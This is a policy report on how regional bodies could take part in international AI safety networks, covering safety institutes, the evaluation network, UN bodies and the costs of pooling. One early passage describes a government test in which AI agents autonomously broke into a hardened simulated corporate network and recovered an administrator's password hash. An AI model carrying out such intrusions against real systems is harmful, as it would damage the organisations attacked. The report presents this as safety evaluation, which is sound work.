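# Roles of regional bodies in international networks for AI safety

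## AI safety institutes, their international network and the kinds of regional body

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Most countries have neither an institute nor a seat in the Network, though many of the same AI systems are available there and pose the same risks.

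A regional body might fill part of that gap. The term covers any organisation that does AI safety work for several countries in one part of the world, whether or not it has legal powers. Such bodies would form a tier between national governments and global bodies. Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa each have an early version, but the three have little in common beyond operating at this level.

### What an AI safety institute does

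The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and by November, after one change of name, it had become the AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recounts this history and compares the institute with its early American and Japanese counterparts. All three were government bodies that relied on technical specialists and worked almost entirely on the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to change or withdraw a model.

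The institutes' main tool was the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. In red teaming, a closely related method, testers try to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or cause harm. Araujo and colleagues see evaluations as central to the institutes' other work, which covers research, standards and cooperation with other governments. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides the work slightly differently, into research, testing and guidance.

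Britain's body has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Although it dropped "safety" from its name, it is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

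A test from late 2026 shows roughly what an evaluation involves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how AISI, the British institute, tested whether AI models can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. It imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

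The network in AISI's cyber range has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on an ordinary attacker's computer connected to the network, but had no login details. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section. The models had to find their own route to that password because AISI had not planted one.

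Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No model had completed an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small and weakly defended network, until April.

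AISI attached many caveats to the result. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' password protections was off. The range was also smaller and tidier than most real networks. A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the result is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of their ability to break in. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

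The NCSC immediately told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch weaknesses within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by four to six months and will probably have comparable hacking ability during 2027. Organisations in countries without an institute will face that ability on the same timetable.

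Such a country would probably find it hard to run a test like this itself. The runs cost little, but The Jakarta Post reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had help from a specialist firm and a national cyber agency. AISI also had versions of the models that ordinary customers do not get, and it often has access to new models before their launch. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate this kind of access, because companies that refuse risk stricter rules. A small government with no AI industry has much less to bargain with.

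A less demanding way to run an institute is to use evaluations that other institutes have developed. Japan planned to do this in 2024, with no research and development of its own in its institute. Araujo and colleagues call this working "downstream". It is probably the realistic model for most newcomers, but it depends on other institutes being willing to share their evaluations.

### How the Network arose

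The Network began as an ambition in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union signed it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They wanted "an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They worded their plans tentatively, writing that steps "may include" strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing, sharing information about models and monitoring harms and incidents, often "as appropriate".

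The network's eventual members differ slightly from the signatories at Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but did not get their own seats, while Kenya, which had not signed, took the last seat, as CSIS recounts. Germany and Italy are still represented indirectly through the EU, which is a member. France has its own seat and is also represented through the EU.

The launch came in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet from the American standards agency that houses the US institute, lists the ten initial members:

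- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The list of members had not changed by July 2026, when they met in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only member from Africa, and Singapore is the only one from Southeast Asia. Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have no members.

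In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, the founding members planned to share their knowledge and technical tools with countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", hoping that more people could then take part in AI safety work. But the statement didn't assign this task to any office or regional partner, or set a budget for it.

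The emphasis then moved towards measurement. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced the network's new name and its own new role as Network Coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The announcement concerns the science of testing and does not mention outreach to countries outside the group. The United States stayed active under the new arrangement. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) presents the discussions as a place to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement.

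Institutes can also cooperate without the Network's other members, so membership does not guarantee a part in every important test. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of the Chinese model's hacking abilities.

### Four kinds of regional body

The existing bodies differ most in who backs them. The EU AI Office is a supranational body within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU's AI Act and represents the EU in the Network. In 2024 the think tank CFG found that no other member's body had regulatory powers, and it argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that the office is not an AI safety institute. CFG worried that one office would struggle to win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them. Araujo and colleagues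 are more willing to call the office an institute, since it has an AI safety unit and acts as an institute internationally.

Governments can also cooperate without handing over any powers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) chose this approach for its AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, which its leaders agreed to set up in a declaration of 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, supports existing ASEAN bodies, such as the working group on AI governance, by sharing expertise and helping with policy. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026).

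A research hub does not need governments as members. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund the Hub, according to the University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. The Hub belongs to a network of laboratories at African public universities, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. Public money from Britain and Canada, both Network members, thus supports a body that aims to represent Africa's priorities but has no authority from any African government to do so.

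Finally, a national institute can do work that its neighbours use. In Southeast Asia the obvious candidate is Singapore's, which grew out of an existing research centre. It and the American and British institutes led the Network's first joint testing exercise, in which several members tested the same AI systems and compared methods and results. Part of the exercise tested performance in several languages, which is of practical importance in Southeast Asia. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore's government also plans to promote shared AI tools for firms in the region when it chairs ASEAN, although that plan concerns using AI more than testing it.

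None of this gives Singapore a mandate from its neighbours, and at least one of them has similar ambitions. In July 2026 Malaysia announced its own safety institute to carry out assessments and red teaming. The government hopes to make the country a regional hub for AI safety, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* (2026).

### What a regional body could do

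Three functions of regional bodies come up repeatedly. A contact point is the named office through which a country or region sends and receives messages on AI safety. Capacity building means giving countries the trained people, tools, computing power and procedures to assess AI risks themselves. The relay function means passing risk information from countries to global bodies, and warnings and methods from global bodies to countries.

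The Zero Energy result shows how these roles would work together. AISI's findings are public online, but a country without an institute may have nobody responsible for reading them. A regional contact point would receive the warning, or ask AISI about it, on behalf of several such countries. As a relay, it would then send the warning to the right national offices with advice suited to local networks. Whether anyone in those offices could judge what the result meant for their own hospitals or banks, or repeat a smaller version of the test, would depend on capacity building.

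Information also has to flow from countries outside the network to its members. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous answers in a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training and testing AI. Testers in London or Washington may never see the failure. Someone nearby would have to write an incident report, a record of a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and send it to a body that collects such records. The signatories at Seoul mentioned monitoring incidents but set up no channel for reports from countries outside their group.

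Proposals often add a fourth function, forming a common regional position. This is more political than relaying reports. An office can pass on a report of a faulty chatbot without its member countries agreeing on anything, but a common position requires them to agree on what they want from AI companies or global bodies and to let someone speak for them. The African Hub has this kind of aim. In the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025), Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI initiative, speaks of getting "Africa's priorities" represented in global debates. Only governments can commit to such priorities, though researchers can argue for them.

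Several kinds of evidence bear on whether regional bodies can do these things well, and each has an obvious weakness. Founding documents record what governments intended, usually in cautious language. Design arguments give reasons why a regional tier ought to help or get in the way, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Case reports describe real bodies, though ASEAN AI SAFE and the African Hub began only in autumn 2025 and have had little time to produce results. Joint tests can reveal failures that testing in one language would miss, but they don't settle who should organise the testing. Surveys count institutes, staff and seats, but a shortage of these does not prove that a regional body would supply them. Regional bodies in aviation, health, financial crime and measurement have much longer records, but their work differs from testing AI models that change every few months.

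## How the global bodies are organised and where a region can take part

The European Union is the only regional body with a seat in the Network. Another regional body, such as one representing Southeast Asia or Africa, would find no application procedure. The Network's mission statement and the announcements of its new name in 2025 and its Seoul meeting in 2026 contain no rules on admission. The United Nations is easier to approach, but its AI bodies assess and discuss the technology without testing it.

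### How the Network works

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it as a forum. They qualified all four of their priorities, including the offer to help countries outside the group, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Those countries can therefore ask for help, but the members are not obliged to give it.

When the Network began, it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed this out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They saw the Network more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. It had no secretariat and no budget, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. CSIS found that members acted by consensus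 or opted in to what interested them.

Britain's role as Network Coordinator seems modest. The UK government spoke only of "helping shape" work on measurement and mentioned no power to admit members. A regional body that wanted to join would probably have to persuade the existing members one by one, starting with the coordinator.

The work began in three tracks, which DataGuidance (2024) lists as the risks of synthetic (AI-generated) content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. According to NIST, the launch also brought more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Australia and Canada later led the writing of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. In it, the supporting members undertook only to use the agenda as a reference when planning their work, a much weaker commitment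 than a joint programme.

Members choose which projects to join. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine members that took part in a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Kenya is one of the nine, but the United States is not. The department does not list Kenya among those at the directors' meeting in July 2025. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) A regional member with enough staff can evidently do demanding technical work.

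The members tend to meet alongside large machine-learning conferences, as they did in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. They also planned a session at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, although India does not belong to the Network. Companies and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul, so non-members can attend some meetings. Attending as a non-member may be the easiest way for a regional body to start, particularly if its researchers already go to these conferences.

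### What the members have agreed about testing

The Network's main product since its change of name has been advice on how to evaluate AI models. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they think that evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they design or run a test
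- report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the purpose, because a model's best performance may differ from its everyday performance
- check for problems at the design and results stages, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- present the main findings in a way that non-specialists can understand
- include estimates of uncertainty and make the conditions realistic
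- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls this consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects much of the American institute's own work. Most of the points are ordinary good measurement practice, which probably made agreement easier. The point on languages and cultures is the most useful to regional bodies, since testers need local speakers to check whether a safeguard works in Swahili or Khmer.

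The members also listed five open questions: whether every evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm), what to test first with limited resources, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

AISI reports that three members have since published their own answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems, Canada's about what to disclose, and France's about working with limited resources. The French advice would suit a regional body with only a few staff. It says an evaluator should first ask which decision the test will inform, who will make it and what result would change it. The evaluator should then run light tests, and move to expensive ones only if the light tests find something.

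The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models developed by others. The members expect businesses and governments outside the Network to need such evaluators too.

The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often itself a language model, grades the model's answers. The evaluator first defines exactly what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, then looks for an existing test that measures it. Some tests no longer help compare the leading models because all of them score close to the maximum. Others give inflated scores because the questions were in a model's training data.

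Evaluators next write a protocol for the prompts, settings and scoring. The scoring has to be the same for every model, but the prompts may have to differ, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. Evaluators therefore try different prompts and settings to draw out a model's abilities, which is called capability elicitation. They should also compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

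A small team could follow most of the guidance, but it does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and a region with few specialists would need help with both. For example, if no test of medical advice exists in a low-resource language, someone has to write one, and a health ministry then has to decide what a score of 70% means for its clinics. The guidance also excludes red teaming.

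So are tests of agents, such as the Zero Energy exercise, although much of the advice also applies to them. Agents raise further questions, including how reliably they repeat a task, which tools to give them and how to isolate them from real systems. The members discussed these difficulties in Seoul and plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance. Most regional bodies will find that guidance harder to apply than the first document, because a realistic environment for an agent takes much longer to build than a list of questions.

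### Proposals for membership tiers, a secretariat and regional seats

In autumn 2024, before the Network's first meeting, three policy organisations published ideas about how to run it. All of them wanted it to involve more countries, but they disagreed about the terms.

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote, lead working groups and, because they would have access to everything the Network shares, need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would be countries whose governments had only recently begun work on AI safety. They could join working groups but not vote. Observers, which could include other countries, international organisations, universities and companies, would contribute to particular projects.

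The IAPS researchers also thought it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join, and mentioned regional institutes that could represent many countries at once. But their tiers have no obvious place for a regional institute, because they define core and associate members as countries. A body like ASEAN AI SAFE would probably be an observer, and the African Hub, which is based at a university, almost certainly would. The EU's seat is an exception to this scheme, and the members could make another exception.

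Working groups might matter more to a region than its formal rank. Adan and colleagues wanted some to be permanent and others to last for a single project. The temporary groups would let the Network try out a new participant at little risk, since a partnership that went badly would end with the project. A joint fund could pay for members that could not afford to take part. A small secretariat would provide support. Its permanent posts would probably go to the United Kingdom and the United States, and up to three others would rotate among the remaining core members.

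CSIS put more weight on contribution, recommending that members' influence depend on the time, money and expertise they invest. It expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge. New members would have to show a minimum level of expertise. Countries below that level could work with the Network through partnerships with larger groups, such as the G20 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries.

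An entry test based on expertise could help a regional body, because a pooled team might pass when none of its countries could alone. Giving the biggest contributors the most say would put the regional body at a disadvantage. CSIS itself thought developing countries might notice risks that the current members had missed, but countries with useful local knowledge often have little money to contribute, so under this plan they would have the least influence over what the Network tests.

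The Future Society, a nonprofit, was the most explicit about regions. *Safer together*, its article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats the EU's seat as a model for "regional AISIs", which could represent groups of countries that lack their own institutes. It also recommends that the Network engage the African Union and ASEAN. The comparison with the EU is only partly convincing because neither organisation has the EU's legal powers over AI, though a regional body can run tests or send people to a working group without such powers.

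The Future Society compared three kinds of secretariat. One that rotates between members, as the G7 presidency does, would spread influence but might lose track of long projects. A permanent office in one country would be steadier, though other members might suspect it of serving its host. An office inside the UN or the OECD could more easily involve countries without institutes, but it would make decisions more slowly and perhaps focus less on the most advanced models. This last option would probably suit a regional body best, because the body could deal with an organisation its governments already know.

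Opinions on China also differed. Adan and colleagues suggested that China could become an associate member, or that particular Chinese institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute at Tsinghua University, could be observers. The Future Society wanted contact with an AI centre that China runs with the BRICS group of emerging economies. CSIS did not discuss Chinese membership. The question affects regions that work with both China and the West, because using one set of tests would be easier for them than using two.

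The Network has announced no tiers, observer status, entry test or weighted voting. Britain's role as coordinator is a little like a permanent office in one country, and members divide project leadership much as working groups would. The Network has also met about every six months, the interval CSIS suggested. These similarities don't show that the members were following the proposals. China is not a member and looks unlikely to become one for now, since NIST lists the wish to "counter authoritarian influence" among the American institute's reasons for taking part.

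Countries that are not members can also deal directly with a single institute. On 12 November 2026, for example, Norway agreed with Britain to explore exchanges between AISI and AI Norway on testing and the risks of advanced systems. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. A regional body could seek a similar arrangement for several countries at once. However, Norway also had clean energy, computing sites and defence cooperation to discuss, and few of the countries without institutes can offer as much.

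### The United Nations

Every country has a voice at the UN, including those with no AI industry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and published its first assessment in July 2026. Its members serve as individual experts, so neither governments nor regions have seats. In September, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts to take part in its work, including people at safety institutes and at the companies developing frontier models. Much of the world has neither, and a regional hub could put forward researchers who would otherwise go unnoticed.

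The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose chief executive was named co-lead of the Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A regional body could attend in its own right or help its member governments prepare a common position. The Dialogue does not test models or make binding rules, so it suits political requests better than technical warnings.

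The Network and the UN bodies could complement each other, but *Safer together* recommends that the Network be selective about its UN work, to protect its independence and technical focus. It also recommends that the UN balance the Network's advice with contributions from other states, so as not to marginalise countries without institutes. Regional bodies could supply some of those contributions.

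### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It launched in July 2026. Chinese leaders have presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the benefits of AI, so it could attract governments that want training and technology and have no seat in the Network.

A regional body would most likely take part through whichever of its governments joined. They might not all join, and the body would then have trouble speaking for all of them. Technical work would be easier to keep neutral. For example, a regional office could collect tests from Chinese and Western sources, try them on local languages and publish the results.

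### The calls for stronger oversight in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a statement on the most advanced AI, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

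In one request, the signatories ask "governments and regional organisations" to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This is close to the work of a regional tier, and regional bodies can cite it when they ask for money or staff. But the signatories did not name any regional organisation to do this work or promise funds.

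The statement calls for mandatory testing but is not binding. It creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Without the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models, the other countries can demand tests but would have difficulty enforcing them on the developers. The call remained open, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

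At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and asked countries to "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes such a convention as a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the one on climate change. Balakrishnan thought AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out verification. Türkiye's president also called for a common international legal framework.

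Balakrishnan wanted every state to have a meaningful stake in the rules, whether or not it had advanced models. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he saw scientific cooperation as one starting point, with comparable tests and fast reporting of serious incidents across borders. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue could provide the foundations. Governments could do much of this work before agreeing on a treaty, and regional bodies could help.

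The climate convention also suggests how a region might join a treaty on AI. It allows a regional organisation to become a party if its member states have given it powers over the subject, and the EU joined on that basis. The EU could probably do the same for AI. ASEAN and the African Union would find it much harder, since their members have kept those powers. They could still coordinate their members' negotiating positions and later help them implement the treaty.

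The most direct reference to the Network is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine AI companies signed in Paris on 9 November. The signatories recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and testing tools.

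A regional body could use that repository without joining any organisation, so it may be more valuable than a vague offer of inclusion. However, only four of the nine governments belong to the Network, so the declaration does not commit the Network to new work. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If they publish evaluations in the same format as governments, a small regional team could compare results from many sources and spend its time on the languages and uses that nobody else has tested.

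### Routes open to a region

The table covers the bodies and the three recent initiatives as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body or initiative | Who may join | What it produces | How a region can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | No admission rule in its mission statement or later announcements; ten members since 2024 | Joint tests, research agendas and guidance on evaluation | The EU has a seat; others can use the guidance, attend open sessions or work with individual institutes |
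| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assessments and thematic briefs | Put forward experts and supply evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Discussion of cooperation and good practice | Attend, or help governments prepare a common position |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | Cooperation on AI, with an emphasis on developing countries | Most likely through governments that join |
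| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Open to leaders of other countries | A non-binding call for testing, shared standards and incident reports | Take up the request to regional organisations; the president of the European Commission has signed |
| Proposed UN framework convention | Undecided; a UN treaty would normally be open to all states | Nothing yet; it could create principles and institutions | Coordinate negotiating positions; the EU might join as a party |
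| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies have signed | Plans for common evaluation methods, a public repository and early warnings | Use the published findings and tools, and contribute local ones if the signatories allow it |

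## The case for and against pooling contact and training work in a region

All of these routes take staff time. As CSIS noted in 2024, a growing number of international AI initiatives compete for the few government officials who know the subject, and a small country may have only one or two. Neighbouring countries could share some of the work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) recommends regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, which would gather expertise and feed it into global discussions. Okolo and Raji expect cooperation in Latin America to help smaller countries in particular, by letting them pool resources and avoid duplicating work.

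Subsidiarity is the usual principle for deciding who should do such work. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2015), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, describe it as a way of dividing tasks between layers of government, with a general preference for the lower ones. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises two reasons for this preference from the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal. The first is the practical one that the lowest level that can do a job effectively should do it. The second is that self-government is valuable in itself, so a community might keep a task even if a higher level would do it more efficiently. The practical reason can count for or against a regional body, depending on the task.

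### Contact points: links and workload

Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations want to exchange warnings about AI. If each deals directly with every other, they need 193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 links, and each country must keep 192 contacts up to date. A single global secretariat needs only 193 links. Eight regional hubs need 193 links to countries and 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links to each other, or 221 in all.

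Counting links is therefore a good argument against having every country deal with every other, but it doesn't favour regional hubs over a single centre, which needs slightly fewer links. Messages between regions would also pass through two hubs instead of one central office, making them more likely to be lost or delayed.

The case for regional hubs is stronger on workload. Each hub would serve about 24 countries, and a global body would deal with eight hubs instead of 193 countries. If the global body sent four urgent warnings a month, and confirming receipt and answering questions took half an hour per recipient, its staff would spend 386 hours a month on this without hubs, which is full-time work for two or three people. With hubs, the global body's staff would spend 16 hours a month, and each hub's staff would spend about 48. The total would rise slightly, to 402 hours, but no single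 office would do most of the work.

The advantage of a regional hub has to come from better follow-up, because a UN agency could absorb two or three extra staff and a global secretariat could set up eight regional desks of its own. A hub that only forwarded emails would be worse than a global mailing list. But hub staff would work in the same time zones and languages as the people they call, and would probably meet them more often than officials in Geneva or New York could.

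The example also assumes regions of equal size. The African Union has 55 member states, more than twice the average, so an African hub would need a larger staff or several smaller offices. If a hub stopped working, all of its countries would lose contact at once, so they should keep a direct line to the global body for emergencies.

In a group without a secretariat, having countries join through a regional body means fewer links between members. The Network's ten members have 45 links among them. If 24 more countries joined separately, there would be 561 links, compared with 55 if one regional body joined on behalf of all 24. The existing members would probably also find it easier to reach consensus with one newcomer than with 24.

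A contact point needs rules as well as contact details. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends specialist cross-border contact points with criteria for escalating a problem and deadlines for responding. Each country would still need someone to take a regional hub's calls, though the hub can reduce the number of foreign offices that person deals with.

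### Ways to build capacity together

The simplest method is to pool staff. A regional body employs a team of specialists, and its member governments call on them. A country that needs an expert in speech recognition for six weeks doesn't have to employ one all year. According to CSIS, the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, most of them technical experts. Many small governments would struggle to recruit that many people with the right skills.

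Shared computing power would cover the machines that run tests and the fees for using commercial models. Researchers often have to assemble these resources themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that the team behind one language benchmark relied on five separate short-term sources of computing. A regional account could replace five applications with one. However, computing power is not always what is missing. Another project, led from Barcelona, tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries and needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. African hospitals supplied the scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the test and analysed the results.

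Shared test sets, which are questions and scoring rules that several countries can reuse, make most sense where neighbours share a language, such as Swahili, Arabic or Spanish. Governments could also agree on what the scores mean. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 21 provisions on safety testing in those jurisdictions' laws and policies. The great majority do not specify a benchmark, a threshold or what would count as failure. A regional team could draft these details once, leaving each government to decide what to do about a model that fails.

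*AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests helping countries with less expertise through shared technical tools and secondments, in which a specialist works for another organisation for a while and then returns. The British and American institutes have already agreed to exchange staff, and Britain and Canada have agreed to share computing resources. A regional body could negotiate secondments for officials from several countries and ask them to teach their neighbours afterwards, but this only works if the officials have suitable jobs to return to.

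Training can reach many more people than secondments. Okolo and Raji want it to go beyond short courses to include fellowships, university research centres and local think tanks. They mention AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants to write policies suited to their own countries. The World Internet Conference recommends regional training backed by long-term technical support and materials in local languages. It would judge the results partly by whether people use, maintain and update the tools, which is a better measure than course attendance.

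### A cost example

How much pooling would save depends on what a national institute costs. CSIS reported in autumn 2024 that the annual budgets of the Network's members "hover around $10 million", which matches the figure Araujo and colleagues give for the American institute in 2024/25. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper for the auditing organisation Eticas, also gives $10 million as an average but cites no source.

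The figure is a rough guide at best. Britain was an exception in 2024, with about $65 million a year, and UK AISI now reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Most of the Network's members are also rich countries, and salaries would be lower in many other places, although providers of models and computing usually charge in US dollars.

In a region of eleven countries, as many as ASEAN has, separate institutes at $10 million each would cost $110 million a year. A regional laboratory with a budget of $30 million, plus a small $1 million office in each country, would cost $41 million, a saving of $69 million, or 63%. The laboratory and office figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, and no existing body has such a budget.

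The same reasoning works for other numbers. Suppose each of *n* countries would spend *F* on work it could share and *L* on work that must stay at home. Separate institutes cost *n*(*F* + *L*). Pooling costs *P* + *nL*, where *P* is the regional budget, including the cost of coordination. Pooling is therefore cheaper whenever *P* is less than *nF*. In the example, *F* is $9 million and *nF* is $99 million, so the $30 million laboratory saves $69 million.

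But the countries might not want full institutes. If each preferred a small one that ran other institutes' tests, at $3 million a year, *F* would be $2 million and *nF* $22 million. Eleven small institutes would cost $33 million a year, less than the pooled version. The laboratory would then be worth its extra cost only if it did work that the small institutes could not, such as writing new tests in local languages.

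Most of these governments were never going to spend $10 million a year on an institute, so it would also be misleading to describe the $69 million as money they would get back. The practical question is whether they could find $41 million, which is about $3.7 million each if split equally, though the poorer members would probably need to pay less. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

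The funding would also have to last. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined twelve projects, all with time-limited resources, and recommend multi-year funding because evaluators need to follow models from one version to the next and build up expertise. A laboratory funded by one-year grants would probably lose staff about as quickly as it trained them.

### What has to stay national

Methods, tools and specialists are fairly easy to share because they are useful in more than one country. Legal powers are much harder to share, because a regional laboratory cannot demand a ministry's records or inspect a hospital's AI system unless national law allows it.

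A regional laboratory could supply technicians to audit AI systems, but it could not force anyone to give them access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe two cases that show how much access matters. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links official records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system for finding fugitives, and the court ordered technical examinations. These showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law restricted it to that list.

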